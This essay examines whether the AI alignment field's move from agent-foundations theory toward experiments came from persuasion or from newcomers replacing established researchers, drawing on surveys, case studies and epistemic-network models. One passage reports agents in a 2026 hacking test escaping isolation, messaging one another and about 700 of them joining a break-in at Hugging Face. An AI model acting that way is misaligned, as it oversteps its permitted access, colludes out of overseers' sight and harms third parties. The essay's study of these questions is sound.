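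The evidence about employers fits the charge better. In 2024, more aspiring connectors were applying to programmes than employers wanted, and MATS decided to favour iterators because they were easier to identify, train and place. Employer demand thus affected whom the programme tried to admit. This could happen without anyone arguing against agent foundations, and someone who still believed in it could lose out simply because there were few jobs.

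Figures on how many alumni stay in the field can't test Wentworth's model, because MATS would count Alice, who left the hard problem for technical governance, as still working on AI safety. A test would need to record which problem each fellow worked on at the start and two years later. If people who began with theory changed topics much more often than experimenters did, but said they still thought theory mattered more, Wentworth's account of selection would look right. If they moved because they no longer thought theory would help, persuasion would explain the change.

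Most technical organisations interviewed in 2025 expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more of the routine work of running experiments. Kidd made a similar prediction and added that better AI agents might make theoretical ideas easier to test. When a commenter asked whether the 2024 predictions had held up, the interviewer replied that MATS hadn't formally checked. If the 2025 prediction comes true, part of the recent preference for experimenters will have reflected how much labour experiments required rather than whether the theorists were right.

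## Do newer alignment researchers think differently, and have established ones changed their minds?

Several groups have surveyed researchers since 2020, and at least one asked alignment researchers for their views and how long they had been in the field. But none of the surveys described here was published with a comparison of newer and more established researchers' views on the disputes in alignment, and none was repeated with the same alignment researchers to see whether they had changed their minds.

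### Opinion before the recent growth

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers which routes to an existential catastrophe they found most likely (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). An existential catastrophe is one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The 75 researchers who answered (56 per cent) disagreed considerably.

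In May 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and received 44 replies, a response rate of about 38 per cent (Bensinger, 2021, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*). He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. The median answer was 20 per cent. He also asked how likely this outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended, and the median answer was 30 per cent.

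Answers varied widely around the medians. One respondent put both probabilities at about 2 per cent, and another put them at 98 and 96 per cent. Everyone who answered had joined the field before most of its present members, so the disagreement over how dangerous AI is predates those newcomers, though they may have changed how many people are on each side.

In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80 per cent of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10 per cent chance to a permanent and drastic loss caused by unsolved technical problems. In 2021 only 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58 per cent) did. He thought this partly reflected changes in the field since 2017, but also that his original claim might have been wrong.

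His second explanation does not require any shift in views. The 80 per cent was one person's guess about his colleagues, whose views nobody had measured in 2017. With 19 respondents, 58 per cent is also compatible with a true share anywhere from about a third to four-fifths. Even if the share did fall, new staff at OpenAI could explain it as easily as people changing their minds. Bensinger sent the survey to people who had recently left OpenAI, a group that most surveys miss, but did not report their answers separately.

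### Researchers' views in 2024

AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. According to its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, it recruited nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and offering to donate $40 to charity for each eligible reply. Nobody knows how many eligible people saw the posts, so the response rate can't be calculated. Most respondents were under 30, and about 40 per cent had been in the field for two years or more.

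They thought interpretability and model evaluations were the most promising kinds of research, and theoretical work the least. But they did not think current research was on track to solve alignment before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. More than 60 per cent supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. So preferring experiments doesn't mean a researcher thinks alignment is easy, and the field could move from theory to experiment without its researchers becoming less worried.

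AE Studio recorded how long respondents had been in the field, but the only comparison by experience it published was of the ratio of men to women. Women made up about 10 per cent of all respondents and about 17 per cent of those with less than six months' experience. They were slightly less likely than men to think of alignment as controlling AI rather than coexisting with it, so a change in who joins the field could shift opinion on that question. The shift would be small, because even a view held by every woman and no man would be only about seven percentage points more common among the newest respondents than among all respondents.

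A comment on AE Studio's post, written on behalf of MATS, comes closer to comparing newcomers with established researchers. Applicants to MATS's summer 2024 programme and researchers interested in mentoring them ranked three kinds of work in the same order, with research on understanding existing models first and theory last. This suggests that applicants were not bringing in an enthusiasm for experiments that established researchers lacked. But both groups had chosen to apply to MATS, and they could have differed a good deal in how much they supported each kind of work despite ranking them the same way.

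AE Studio also surveyed about 250 members of the effective altruism movement who were not doing technical alignment research. When a reader asked whether more involved members cared more about AI risk, AE Studio split the sample by years in the movement, using various cutoffs, and found no significant difference at any of them. But years in the movement are a poor substitute for years in a research field, and many respondents worked on global health or animal welfare.

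The alignment data are public, so anyone could make the missing comparison between newer and more experienced respondents, but it would detect only large differences. If 50 respondents have at least two years' experience and 75 have less, their opinions would have to differ by about 18 percentage points before chance could be confidently ruled out. One reader also suspected that a long survey from a little-known company had attracted junior people and those loosely attached to the field. AE Studio replied that about 80 per cent of the sample had funding for their work and about 75 per cent had been doing it for more than a year. This answers the concern that respondents were not researchers, but the sample could still lack the most senior people.

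The survey does give a reason to distrust casual impressions of what the field believes. AE Studio asked respondents for their own answers and for predictions of their colleagues' answers. They predicted the ranking of research directions well, but wrongly thought that most colleagues expected AGI within five years. They also underestimated how hopeful colleagues were about making significant progress before AGI arrived. Researchers who misjudge the views of the whole field are unlikely to judge newcomers' views much better.

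### The people who might join

Many entrants to alignment come from machine learning, so the views of machine-learning researchers outside alignment are relevant. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and got 111 responses (about 10 per cent), ten of them from AI safety researchers.

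Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. The safety researchers mostly leaned towards the second view. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they rated the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated 1.6 on average, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry.

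Few respondents knew the field's basic ideas well. One example is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of the term. Those who knew it better were less likely to think that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

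The evidence for this is thin. The strongest of these correlations was −0.30, so familiarity accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in that belief. The cause could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field also gave respondents one of four short texts and then asked for their views again. Three texts warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI. Views moved slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant. Five minutes' reading is a weak test of persuasion, and only 87 people reached this stage, so the result doesn't show that experts are closed to argument.

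People choose whether to join alignment research, so newcomers may not share the typical opinions of this pool. If they were drawn from it at random and kept their opinions, they would make the field less worried about catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how strong such self-selection can be. People who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave an average probability of 50.5 per cent to extinction or severe disempowerment by AI, before hearing any of it. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2 per cent and a median of 5 per cent. The wording and the dates differed, so self-selection may not explain the whole gap.

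In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) used 97 interviews to study which AI researchers are open to persuasion, asking whether facts such as their background could predict which conversations would still have an effect months later. Going back to the same people is the right design, but Gates called the analysis messy and gave up on publishing the steps behind it. Most of the subjects were also potential entrants to the field, whereas Planck's claim is about people already in it.

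### The missing comparison

The most recent survey with data on researchers' experience is *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026). It covered 93 researchers in AI safety and AI ethics, most of them found through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Respondents had an average of 4.4 years' experience, and a third had two years or less. Some of those years may have come before any work on safety, because the question covered research on "AI or AI-related topics".

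Bo and colleagues asked a small sample of researchers about studies with human subjects, such as interviews and experiments on users. Technical researchers did fewer such studies than social scientists and rated them as less useful. But when respondents rated the seriousness of four AI risks, including human extinction, their ratings did not differ significantly by discipline. An influx of researchers from machine learning might therefore change a field's methods much more than its level of concern.

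| Survey | Respondents | Time in the field recorded? | Opinions compared by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | No | Organisation and role |
| AE Studio, 2024 | About 125 alignment researchers | Yes | Gender and personality |
| Field, 2025 | 111 AI experts, 10 of them in safety | Only years in machine learning | Job and knowledge of safety concepts |
| Bo and colleagues, 2026 | 93 safety and ethics researchers | Only years in AI research | Discipline |

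In 2026 the research group CaML also put disputed questions to a panel of 15 alignment researchers and to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, and planned to compare their answers. This would compare chosen experts with volunteers rather than early entrants to the field with late ones.

Stable results are hard to interpret when they aren't separated by when respondents joined the field. In February 2026, 59 leaders in work on existential risk gave a median probability of 25 per cent to human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. This is close to Bensinger's medians of 20 and 30 per cent, although most of the field's membership had turned over in the meantime. Views may hardly have moved, or established members may have become more worried while less worried people joined. The similarity may also mean nothing, because the questions differed and the organisers of the 2026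 meeting chose whom to invite, partly for their views, according to one critic commenting on the results.

### Three pioneers who disagreed

Individual cases can at least show that established researchers change their minds, and why. The best-known cases come from machine learning. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. In the spring of 2023 they were 75, 59 and 62.

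Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years or more away, but no longer thought so. He had spent years trying to make computers learn more like brains do, and had come to suspect that digital systems already had a better way of learning, partly because many copies of a model can share what each has learned.

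In March 2023, Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In July he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and other leading researchers had cut their estimate of the time to human-level AI from decades or centuries to years or decades. He also wrote that summer about how hard it is for researchers to accept that their life's work might do harm.

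LeCun drew a different conclusion from the same systems. He argued that language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan, and that engineers would make more capable systems safe as they built them, as they had done with aircraft engines. Field cites him as someone who thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero.

These cases count against the age claim, since the oldest of the three publicly reversed himself and the two younger men ended up on opposite sides. But they don't show persuasion among alignment researchers, because Hinton and Bengio were established in machine learning, not in alignment. Bengio later founded LawZero, a safety research organisation, at 61, so he is an entrant to alignment despite his age. In the accounting identity, his change of mind would count as entry because it happened before he joined the field.

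### Alignment researchers who moved, and some who stayed put

MIRI's leaders changed their minds about their own research. In December 2020 they announced that a largely unpublished line of work, begun in 2017, had mostly failed, and in 2024 they turned to policy. Their opponents could take both as a concession that the theorists' programme had not worked. But MIRI's leaders remained as pessimistic as before about how hard alignment is, and did not conclude that experiments would work instead. They decided that governments had to stop the development of more powerful AI.

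Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made that case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), with arguments close to those Yudkowsky had made for years. John Wentworth, another established theorist, also did not accept that experiments on present models address the main problem. In December 2024 he criticised the field for drifting towards easy problems.

Alex Turner moved the other way. As a doctoral student he proved theorems suggesting that optimal agents tend to seek power, and people worried about AI often cited them. He later decided that this work was misguided. The theorems treat reward as the goal an agent pursues, but in his view reward in training mainly shapes a system's habits and need not become its goal. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) rejects several other standard arguments too. Turner changed his mind about how the mathematics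 relates to real systems, which is what theorists and experimenters dispute. He gave a reason that other theorists could examine, but many of them did not accept it.

Evan Hubinger is harder to classify, because he moved from theory to experiments but kept the worry he started with. He worked at MIRI and was lead author on an influential 2019 theoretical paper about how a trained system could come to pursue a goal different from the one it was trained on. He then joined Anthropic, where he has led experiments that deliberately create such failures in language models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he wrote that most current models seem fairly well aligned but that he was still very worried about future ones, partly because of the difficulty of overseeing systems whose work people cannot check and the effects of training models to pursue goals over long periods.

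Jan Leike, his colleague at Anthropic, is more hopeful. Leike's January 2026 essay, *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable*, pointed to tests in which newer models misbehaved less. He was already optimistic in December 2022, when he was at OpenAI and wrote *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. His confidence may have grown since then, but he did not change from a pessimist to an optimist. His doctoral thesis was on the mathematics of idealised learning agents, so training in theory does not always produce a pessimist.

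Hubinger and Leike work at the same company and have access to much of the same evidence. They largely agree about present models but disagree about how much researchers can infer from them about later ones. This is one of the field's original disputes, and although both men take experiments seriously, years of experiments have not settled it between them.

### Why public converts mislead

A list of well-known researchers who changed their minds cannot show how often researchers do so. People who keep their views have nothing to announce, and those whose views shift gradually may never notice a change worth writing about. Newspapers are also more likely to cover an AI pioneer who comes to fear his own work than a worried researcher who becomes slightly less worried.

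Suppose 20 researchers in a field become more optimistic and 5 become more pessimistic. If 2 of the first group and 4 of the second write about it, readers will see twice as many shifts toward pessimism as toward optimism, although most of the researchers who changed their minds became more optimistic.

People's jobs may also affect what they say in public. Someone at an AI company may find it awkward to say that the company's methods will fail, and someone at an organisation that campaigns against AI development may find it awkward to say that they might work. Junior people have more to lose than senior ones, as Messeri argued about geologists. Similarly, Bo and colleagues report that supervisors in AI research often discouraged junior researchers who wanted to study human subjects, and that some junior researchers hid their interest in doing so. If people hide an interest in a research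 method, some probably also hide their views on whether their employer's research is useful.

The established researchers in these examples are also unusually prominent, and most have written about alignment for years. Their public commitment might make them slower to change their minds than a typical researcher, or their greater knowledge might make them quicker to see when an argument fails. Telling which effect is stronger would require data on less prominent researchers.

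### Events that reached every cohort

Some events can change the views of new and established researchers at the same time, because both groups learn of them at once. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

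In age-period-cohort terms, such an event produces a period effect. It need not move everyone in the same direction, since a pessimist can see an early version of the behaviour that theorists predicted, while an optimist can point out that people detected the attack and investigated it. But if it did raise concern across the field, the accounting identity would split the effect of this single cause between persuasion and entry. Suppose the event makes everyone ten points more likely to hold some view, and half the members at the next survey joined after the last one. The change among those who stayed adds five points, which count as persuasion. The entrants heard the same news, many of them before they joined, and add another five points, which count as entry.

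Also in July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter. That is roughly three times the 373 safety staff that Glass.ai had counted at four leading companies, so most of the signatories probably worked on something other than safety. A signature shows only that someone agreed with the text when they signed it, so a long list of names can come from persuasion, recruitment of people who already agreed, or people who had held the view for years and finally had something to sign.

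### How much could persuasion explain?

Even without a survey of cohorts, the field's growth limits how much persuasion can have shifted its overall views. When established researchers change their minds, the overall view shifts only in proportion to their share of the current field. Rough headcounts suggest that the field doubled between 2022 and 2025, and if it did, researchers who were already in it in 2022 make up at most half of it now.

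If nobody left, persuasion could therefore at most halve the share of the field that holds a view, and only if every established researcher who held it gave it up. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of researchers who thought agent foundations essential fell from 40 per cent in 2022 to 15 per cent in 2025. The table shows how much of this 25-point fall could come from each source, if the people who left had the same mix of views as those who stayed.

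| | Persuasion | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 5 to 20 points | 5 to 20 points |
| 10% of earlier members leave each year | 0 to 15 points | 10 to 25 points |

In the first row, persuasion must explain some of the change, though there is a limit to how much it can explain. If no stayer had changed their mind, the view's share would be at least 20 per cent, even if every entrant rejected it. In the second row, stayers are only 36 per cent of the field in 2025, so the limit is lower and persuasion may explain none of the change.

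These limits depend on who counts as a member of the field. In AE Studio's sample, about 40 per cent had been in the field for at least two years. Among Bo and colleagues' respondents, who included many academics and could count any AI research as experience, 85 per cent reported at least two years. If opinion among people with at least two years' experience changed by 20 points, overall opinion would move by 8 points in the first group and 17 in the second.

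Organisational headcounts give a narrower estimate of how much of the shift away from agent foundations came from researchers switching to experiments, though they measure what people work on, not what they believe. The share of the field at agent foundations organisations fell by 3.1 points between 2022 and 2025. MIRI's ten technical researchers are the only theorists on the list who could have switched when their organisation stopped doing theory. If all ten switched and stayed in the field, they account for 1.7 of the 3.1 points, since ten people are 1.7 per cent of 604. Switching therefore explains at most a little over half of the fall, and none of it if all ten left technical research. The true figure is probably towards the lower end, because MIRI itself moved into policy. This estimate leaves out any theorists who changed topic inside other organisations.

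The range for beliefs is much wider. AE Studio's respondents rated theory as the least promising approach in 2024, but the 2020 and 2021 surveys covered risk rather than research directions, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. If support for theory fell by no more than about a third between 2022 and 2025, persuasion could account for anywhere from none to all of the fall.

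## Is a consensus reached by replacement less likely to be right?

If newcomers turned out to account for most of the move away from agent foundations, a sceptic could argue that fellowship programmes and employers chose them for reasons unrelated to whether the field needs agent foundations. Their agreement that it doesn't would then be no evidence on the question, and the field would have ended the dispute without resolving it.

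This wouldn't show that the new majority is wrong, since a view can spread for bad reasons and still be true. But it would matter to outsiders who rely on what most researchers believe.

### Whether newcomers are good judges

Newcomers may be better judges than the people they join. Someone who entered the field in 2024 hasn't spent fifteen years publicly defending a position, and Kuhn expected new paradigms to come from people less bound by a field's habits. David Hull, one of the three researchers who studied Darwin's converts, later argued that scientists seldom try hard to refute their own ideas. He thought science corrects itself anyway because other scientists, with different interests, are glad to refute those ideas. A field therefore needs people who gain nothing from the established view. But newcomers have interests too, and someone hired to run experiments has a reason from the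 start to think experiments are informative.

Newcomers also have experience with systems that didn't exist when the founders wrote their main arguments. A researcher who has spent two years training language models has seen how they respond to correction and where they misbehave. This evidence is relevant, though researchers dispute how far it extends to stronger systems. To the extent that employers hire for such experience, they are selecting people for knowledge that bears on which views are right.

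Skill with present models can also be correlated with an opinion without being evidence for it. Suppose 1,000 people might join the field, and half of them think that experiments on present models are enough. Those people have more reason to learn how to run such experiments, so suppose that 300 of them have the skills employers want, compared with 100 of the 500 doubters. An employer who tests only for skill will then choose from a group in which 75 per cent think experiments are enough, up from 50 per cent, even though no one has learned anything new about alignment.

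### What a majority is worth as evidence

A majority is evidence for a view only if it would have been less likely to form had the view been false. Suppose opinions respond somewhat to the truth, so that 60 per cent of potential entrants think experiments are enough if they are, and 40 per cent think so if they aren't. With the same link between skill and opinion as before, the share of skilled candidates who think experiments are enough is 82 per cent if they are and 67 per cent if they aren't.

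An outsider who hears only that most researchers think experiments are enough learns nothing about whether they are right, because most would think so whether or not it were true. The exact share would be informative, but only to someone who knew how strongly hiring favours the view. The newcomers' agreement can therefore be evidence, contrary to the sceptic's claim, though the sceptic is right that a simple majority may not be.

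Shared mistakes weaken the evidence further. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation r. The variance of their average estimate is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

The average of m people with unrelated errors would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people to whom the group is equivalent:

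m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

With 600 people and r = 0.1, m is about 10. The table gives other cases, including one with 30 people, which may have been the size of the field in 2015.

| Correlation of errors (r) | 30 people | 600 people | 1,200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 86 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

m can never exceed 1/r, however large the group is. At a correlation of 0.1, growing from 30 people to 600 adds the equivalent of about two independent judges, and doubling to 1,200 adds almost nothing. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found the same pattern in a more general model, where the value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

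These values of r are assumptions, because nobody has measured the correlation among alignment researchers, and it surely varies between pairs. The discount also applies to incumbents. The early community read the same essays on the same forum, so its errors may well have been more closely correlated than those of people who arrived later from physics, security and machine learning. Agreement between differently trained groups is stronger evidence. If two groups of 300 each had an internal correlation of 0.1 and no correlation with each other, together they would count as 19 people instead of 10.

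People can also agree because they have heard one another's conclusions. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025) illustrates this with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and announce which colour they think is more common. The fourth person draws two blues and a red, but has heard three others say red. The first speaker must have drawn at least two reds, so the first and fourth draws together contain either three of each colour or four reds and two blues, which already makes red the better guess. The third speaker would have said red whatever he drew, so his announcement adds very little. Everyone later reasons the same way, and the group can settle on red even if most of the marbles they drew were blue.

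A new researcher who adopts the majority view because most people hold it is like a late player in an information cascade game, in which people announce their guesses in turn after hearing the earlier ones. In laboratory versions of the game, groups do waste information by copying earlier guesses, and participants give later announcements more weight than they deserve. An outsider who counts every researcher's opinion equally makes the same mistake. The comparison is limited because researchers can publish their reasons as well as their conclusions, and one person with strong enough evidence can stop others from copying the majority.

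A change of mind by someone with a reputation at stake is usually better evidence for a view than a new entrant's agreement. Suppose an established theorist has a 20 per cent chance of being converted to the view that experiments are enough if it is true, and a 2 per cent chance if it is false. Her conversion then multiplies the odds that the view is true by ten. If an entrant has an 80 per cent chance of holding the view if it is true and a 60 per cent chance if it is false, his opinion multiplies the odds by only four-thirds, so it takes eight independent entrants to match one convert. Theorists who heard the same case and weren't converted are evidence against the view, and at these rates eleven or twelve of them cancel out one convert.

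The figures are invented, but they show why outsiders have less reason to trust a consensus of entrants than an equally large consensus of converts. For someone who examines the evidence directly, how the consensus formed doesn't make the entrants' view less likely to be true.

### When a dispute is resolved

The sceptic's last step needs a definition of "resolved". Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, offers one for a dispute between two theories that both face unsolved problems. Scientists have resolved such a dispute when they have given both theories a chance and only one has overcome its problems.

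By this standard, chemists had resolved the dispute over phlogiston by 1804. Kitcher grants that Joseph Priestley was probably unreasonable to defend the theory for so long, but thinks chemistry was better off because he and a few others gave it "every last chance".

The dispute over agent foundations doesn't meet the standard. MIRI's leaders say its research mostly failed, but only a small group ever worked on it. Experimenters still haven't solved their main problem, which is showing that results on present models hold for much stronger ones. The sceptic is therefore right that the dispute remains open, but it would be just as open if persuasion alone had produced the same majority.

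Kitcher's larger question is how a community should divide its members between rival approaches. He imagines chemists who have two methods for finding the structure of an important molecule. Everyone agrees that the first is more promising, so every rational chemist uses it. If it is the wrong method for this molecule, they never find the structure.

In one version of his model, method i succeeds with probability pᵢ(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ) when n people use it. Here pᵢ is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly it responds to extra people. Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed. With N people in all, the number who should use the first method is

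n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k

If 100 chemists all use the first method, with k = 0.05, p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.3, their chance of success is 50 per cent. The best division between the two methods, 55 to 45, raises it to 74 per cent.

Ambition can bring a community close to this division. If everyone working on the successful method has an equal chance of a prize, some chemists will prefer the less crowded method. In the example they settle at 66 to 34, and the chance of success is 73 per cent. This result depends on the prize going to someone who turns out to be right. Alignment researchers need jobs long before anyone knows who was right, so a theorist may be unable to wait for the reward.

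The same formula can roughly check how alignment researchers are now divided between approaches. In the 2025 count, 8 of 604 technical researchers worked at agent foundations organisations. Suppose it takes 200 people to realise 63 per cent of an approach's potential (k = 0.005). A split of 596 to 8 is then best only if everything else is about 19 times as promising as agent foundations. Some researchers do think so, but the comparison treats all other work as one method, and the count misses theorists who work alone or in mixed groups.

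The answer also changes if an approach yields almost nothing until enough people work on it. Eight people may then be too few to achieve anything, and a researcher who switches to the neglected approach alone accomplishes little. Kitcher suggests that laboratory heads can solve this by moving their whole group at once. Such a move can also leave an approach with no one working on it, as MIRI's did when it gave up most of its technical research.

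For choosing between theories, Kitcher compares what the community stands to gain and lose. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that each theory is true, with the first more probable. If everyone works on the true theory, the community gains u₁, and if everyone works on the false one, it loses u₁. If it divides its efforts and resolves the dispute, it gains a smaller amount, u₂. A true theory that gets enough people overcomes its problems with probability p. Dividing is better when

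pu₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁

With p = 0.5 and u₂ = 0.8u₁, the community should divide if the leading theory has a 60 per cent chance of being true, but not if it has an 80 per cent chance. This assumes that the gain and loss are equal, but many alignment researchers think a serious mistake could be irreversible. If the loss were five times the gain, having everyone work on a theory with an 80 per cent chance of being true would have a negative expected value, and dividing would be better.

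Kitcher also distinguishes believing a theory from working on it. A whole community can believe the better-supported theory while some members work on its rival. So research on agent foundations could continue even if a new majority rejected it, as long as someone still funded the work. MATS's theory track, for example, provides such support.

### How a community can settle too early

Persuasion can also end research on a correct idea. In 1875 two bacteriologists proposed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In 1954 an American specialist examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that doesn't show the responsible species well. The study was careful and widely read, and most researchers dropped the idea for over twenty years, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it. They won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2005.

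Kevin Zollman modelled this kind of failure in 2007 and 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with doctors choosing between two drugs. The doctors all know that the old drug works half the time. The new one works 50.1 per cent of the time, but they know only that it is slightly better or slightly worse than the old one. In each round, every doctor prescribes whichever drug seems better, perhaps 1,000 times, and updates their beliefs using the results from their own and their contacts' patients.

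Doctors learn nothing about the new drug by prescribing the old one. If an unlucky run of results convinces every doctor that the new drug is worse, they all stop using it and never discover their mistake. This happens more often when every doctor sees every result. When each doctor hears from only two others, a misleading run of results reaches fewer of them at once, and somebody is likely to keep using the new drug long enough to show that it works. Zollman concluded that a community needs "transient diversity", disagreement that lasts long enough for a fair test and then ends. Stubborn initial beliefs can also sustain this disagreement. But when he combined stubborn doctors with sparse communication, the group often failed to agree.

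Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations over a much wider range of conditions. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each per round, the advantage of sparse communication was below two percentage points once the new drug worked 51 per cent of the time, and it vanished by 52.5 per cent. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, full communication led to the right drug in 99.12 per cent of runs and sparse communication in all of them. However, the sparse groups took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected groups.

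Limiting communication therefore helps only when a small group has little data and the options are nearly equal. Transient diversity, however, was beneficial in all the models they discuss, and they recommend other ways to maintain it, such as having some researchers keep exploring both options or requiring more data before anyone rejects a theory. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, likewise find several ways to avoid settling too early, but warn that the gains in accuracy often come with large downsides.

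Alignment has hundreds of researchers, enough to make early error unlikely in the model. But the model's doctors see whether their patients recover, while alignment researchers can't yet observe whether a method works on systems far more capable than people. The model fits the field better in another way, since research on one approach may reveal little about its rival. An experiment on a language model rarely tests whether a mathematical theory of agents would have succeeded with more effort. If almost everyone runs experiments, the field stops getting evidence about the theory, and the lack of recent results starts to look like a reason to ignore it.

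### What leaves with the last defenders

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that a theory's failures often become visible only when scientists compare it with a rival. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) explores this idea in a simulation of the phlogiston dispute. Some agents hold both theories, with a degree of support for each, while others have a single set of estimates. At first the simulated solids lose weight when they burn, as the phlogiston theory predicts, but after 80 rounds they start to gain it. Agents with two theories become uncertain, then switch to oxygen. Agents with one set of estimates merely adjust the weight they expect, with no sign that their explanation has changed.

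A field in which no one still holds the minority view might respond to failures in the same way. If a safety method fails on a new model, researchers may adjust it and carry on. Someone who had predicted the failure for a general reason could tell them which other methods would probably fail too. The simulation can't show how often this happens, because its agents receive both theories ready-made and never lose either.

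Written arguments preserve only part of a position. Anyone can still read MIRI's papers and the early LessWrong debates, but readers may not know which objections the position's defenders had already answered, or which of their own arguments they had come to think weak. People who know the work may help others use it. Old Soviet papers, for example, drew more American citations after émigré researchers arrived in the United States.

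A lost position can also return when new evidence appears, as continental drift did in the 1950s. Alexander du Toit kept developing the idea while most geologists still rejected it. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for his persistence, even if the evidence at the time was against him. Agent foundations is in less danger than drift was, since most of its leading figures are alive and still publish. The greater risk is that few people will learn the position well enough to defend it after them.

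### When incumbents stay too long

The founders of a field can also be wrong, and slow turnover then prolongs their mistakes. Suppose that 24 of 30 founders hold a mistaken view, and that 5 per cent of those who still hold it give it up each year. If nobody joins, about 14 of the 30 still hold it after ten years, or 48 per cent. If 70 people join and only 30 per cent of them share it, the figure falls to 35 per cent. In this example, replacement corrects the field faster than persuasion alone.

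Founders also tend to have influence out of proportion to their numbers. Zollman reviews models in which people repeatedly average their opinions with those of their contacts. The group ends up counting its best-connected members' opinions many times over, and two laboratory experiments found the same bias. This bias helps if the best-connected people are also the most reliable, but in a young field they may be well connected mainly because they arrived first.

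Eminent scientists may also deter outsiders, and Zollman told Undark that superstars might needlessly narrow the range of methods in a field. His argument for diversity therefore also applies against turnover that is too slow. Biomedical researchers now wait longer for independence, with the average age at a first major NIH grant rising from about 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2016.

Kitcher's praise of Priestley depends on how few chemists still agreed with him by then. A handful of holdouts did chemistry very little harm and protected it in case the majority was wrong. If most chemists had held out as long and had controlled the teaching posts, students would have gone on learning a false theory for decades.

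In alignment, some of the founders' early assumptions look doubtful even to people who once relied on them. Turner, for example, has rejected his own theorems. Researchers who came to the field through language models were probably quicker to question those assumptions because they had never built a career on them. But they formed their own assumptions by working with the models of the early 2020s. If the field stops growing, they could hold its senior posts for thirty years, and anyone who found a mistake in their approach would have to persuade them or wait for them to retire.
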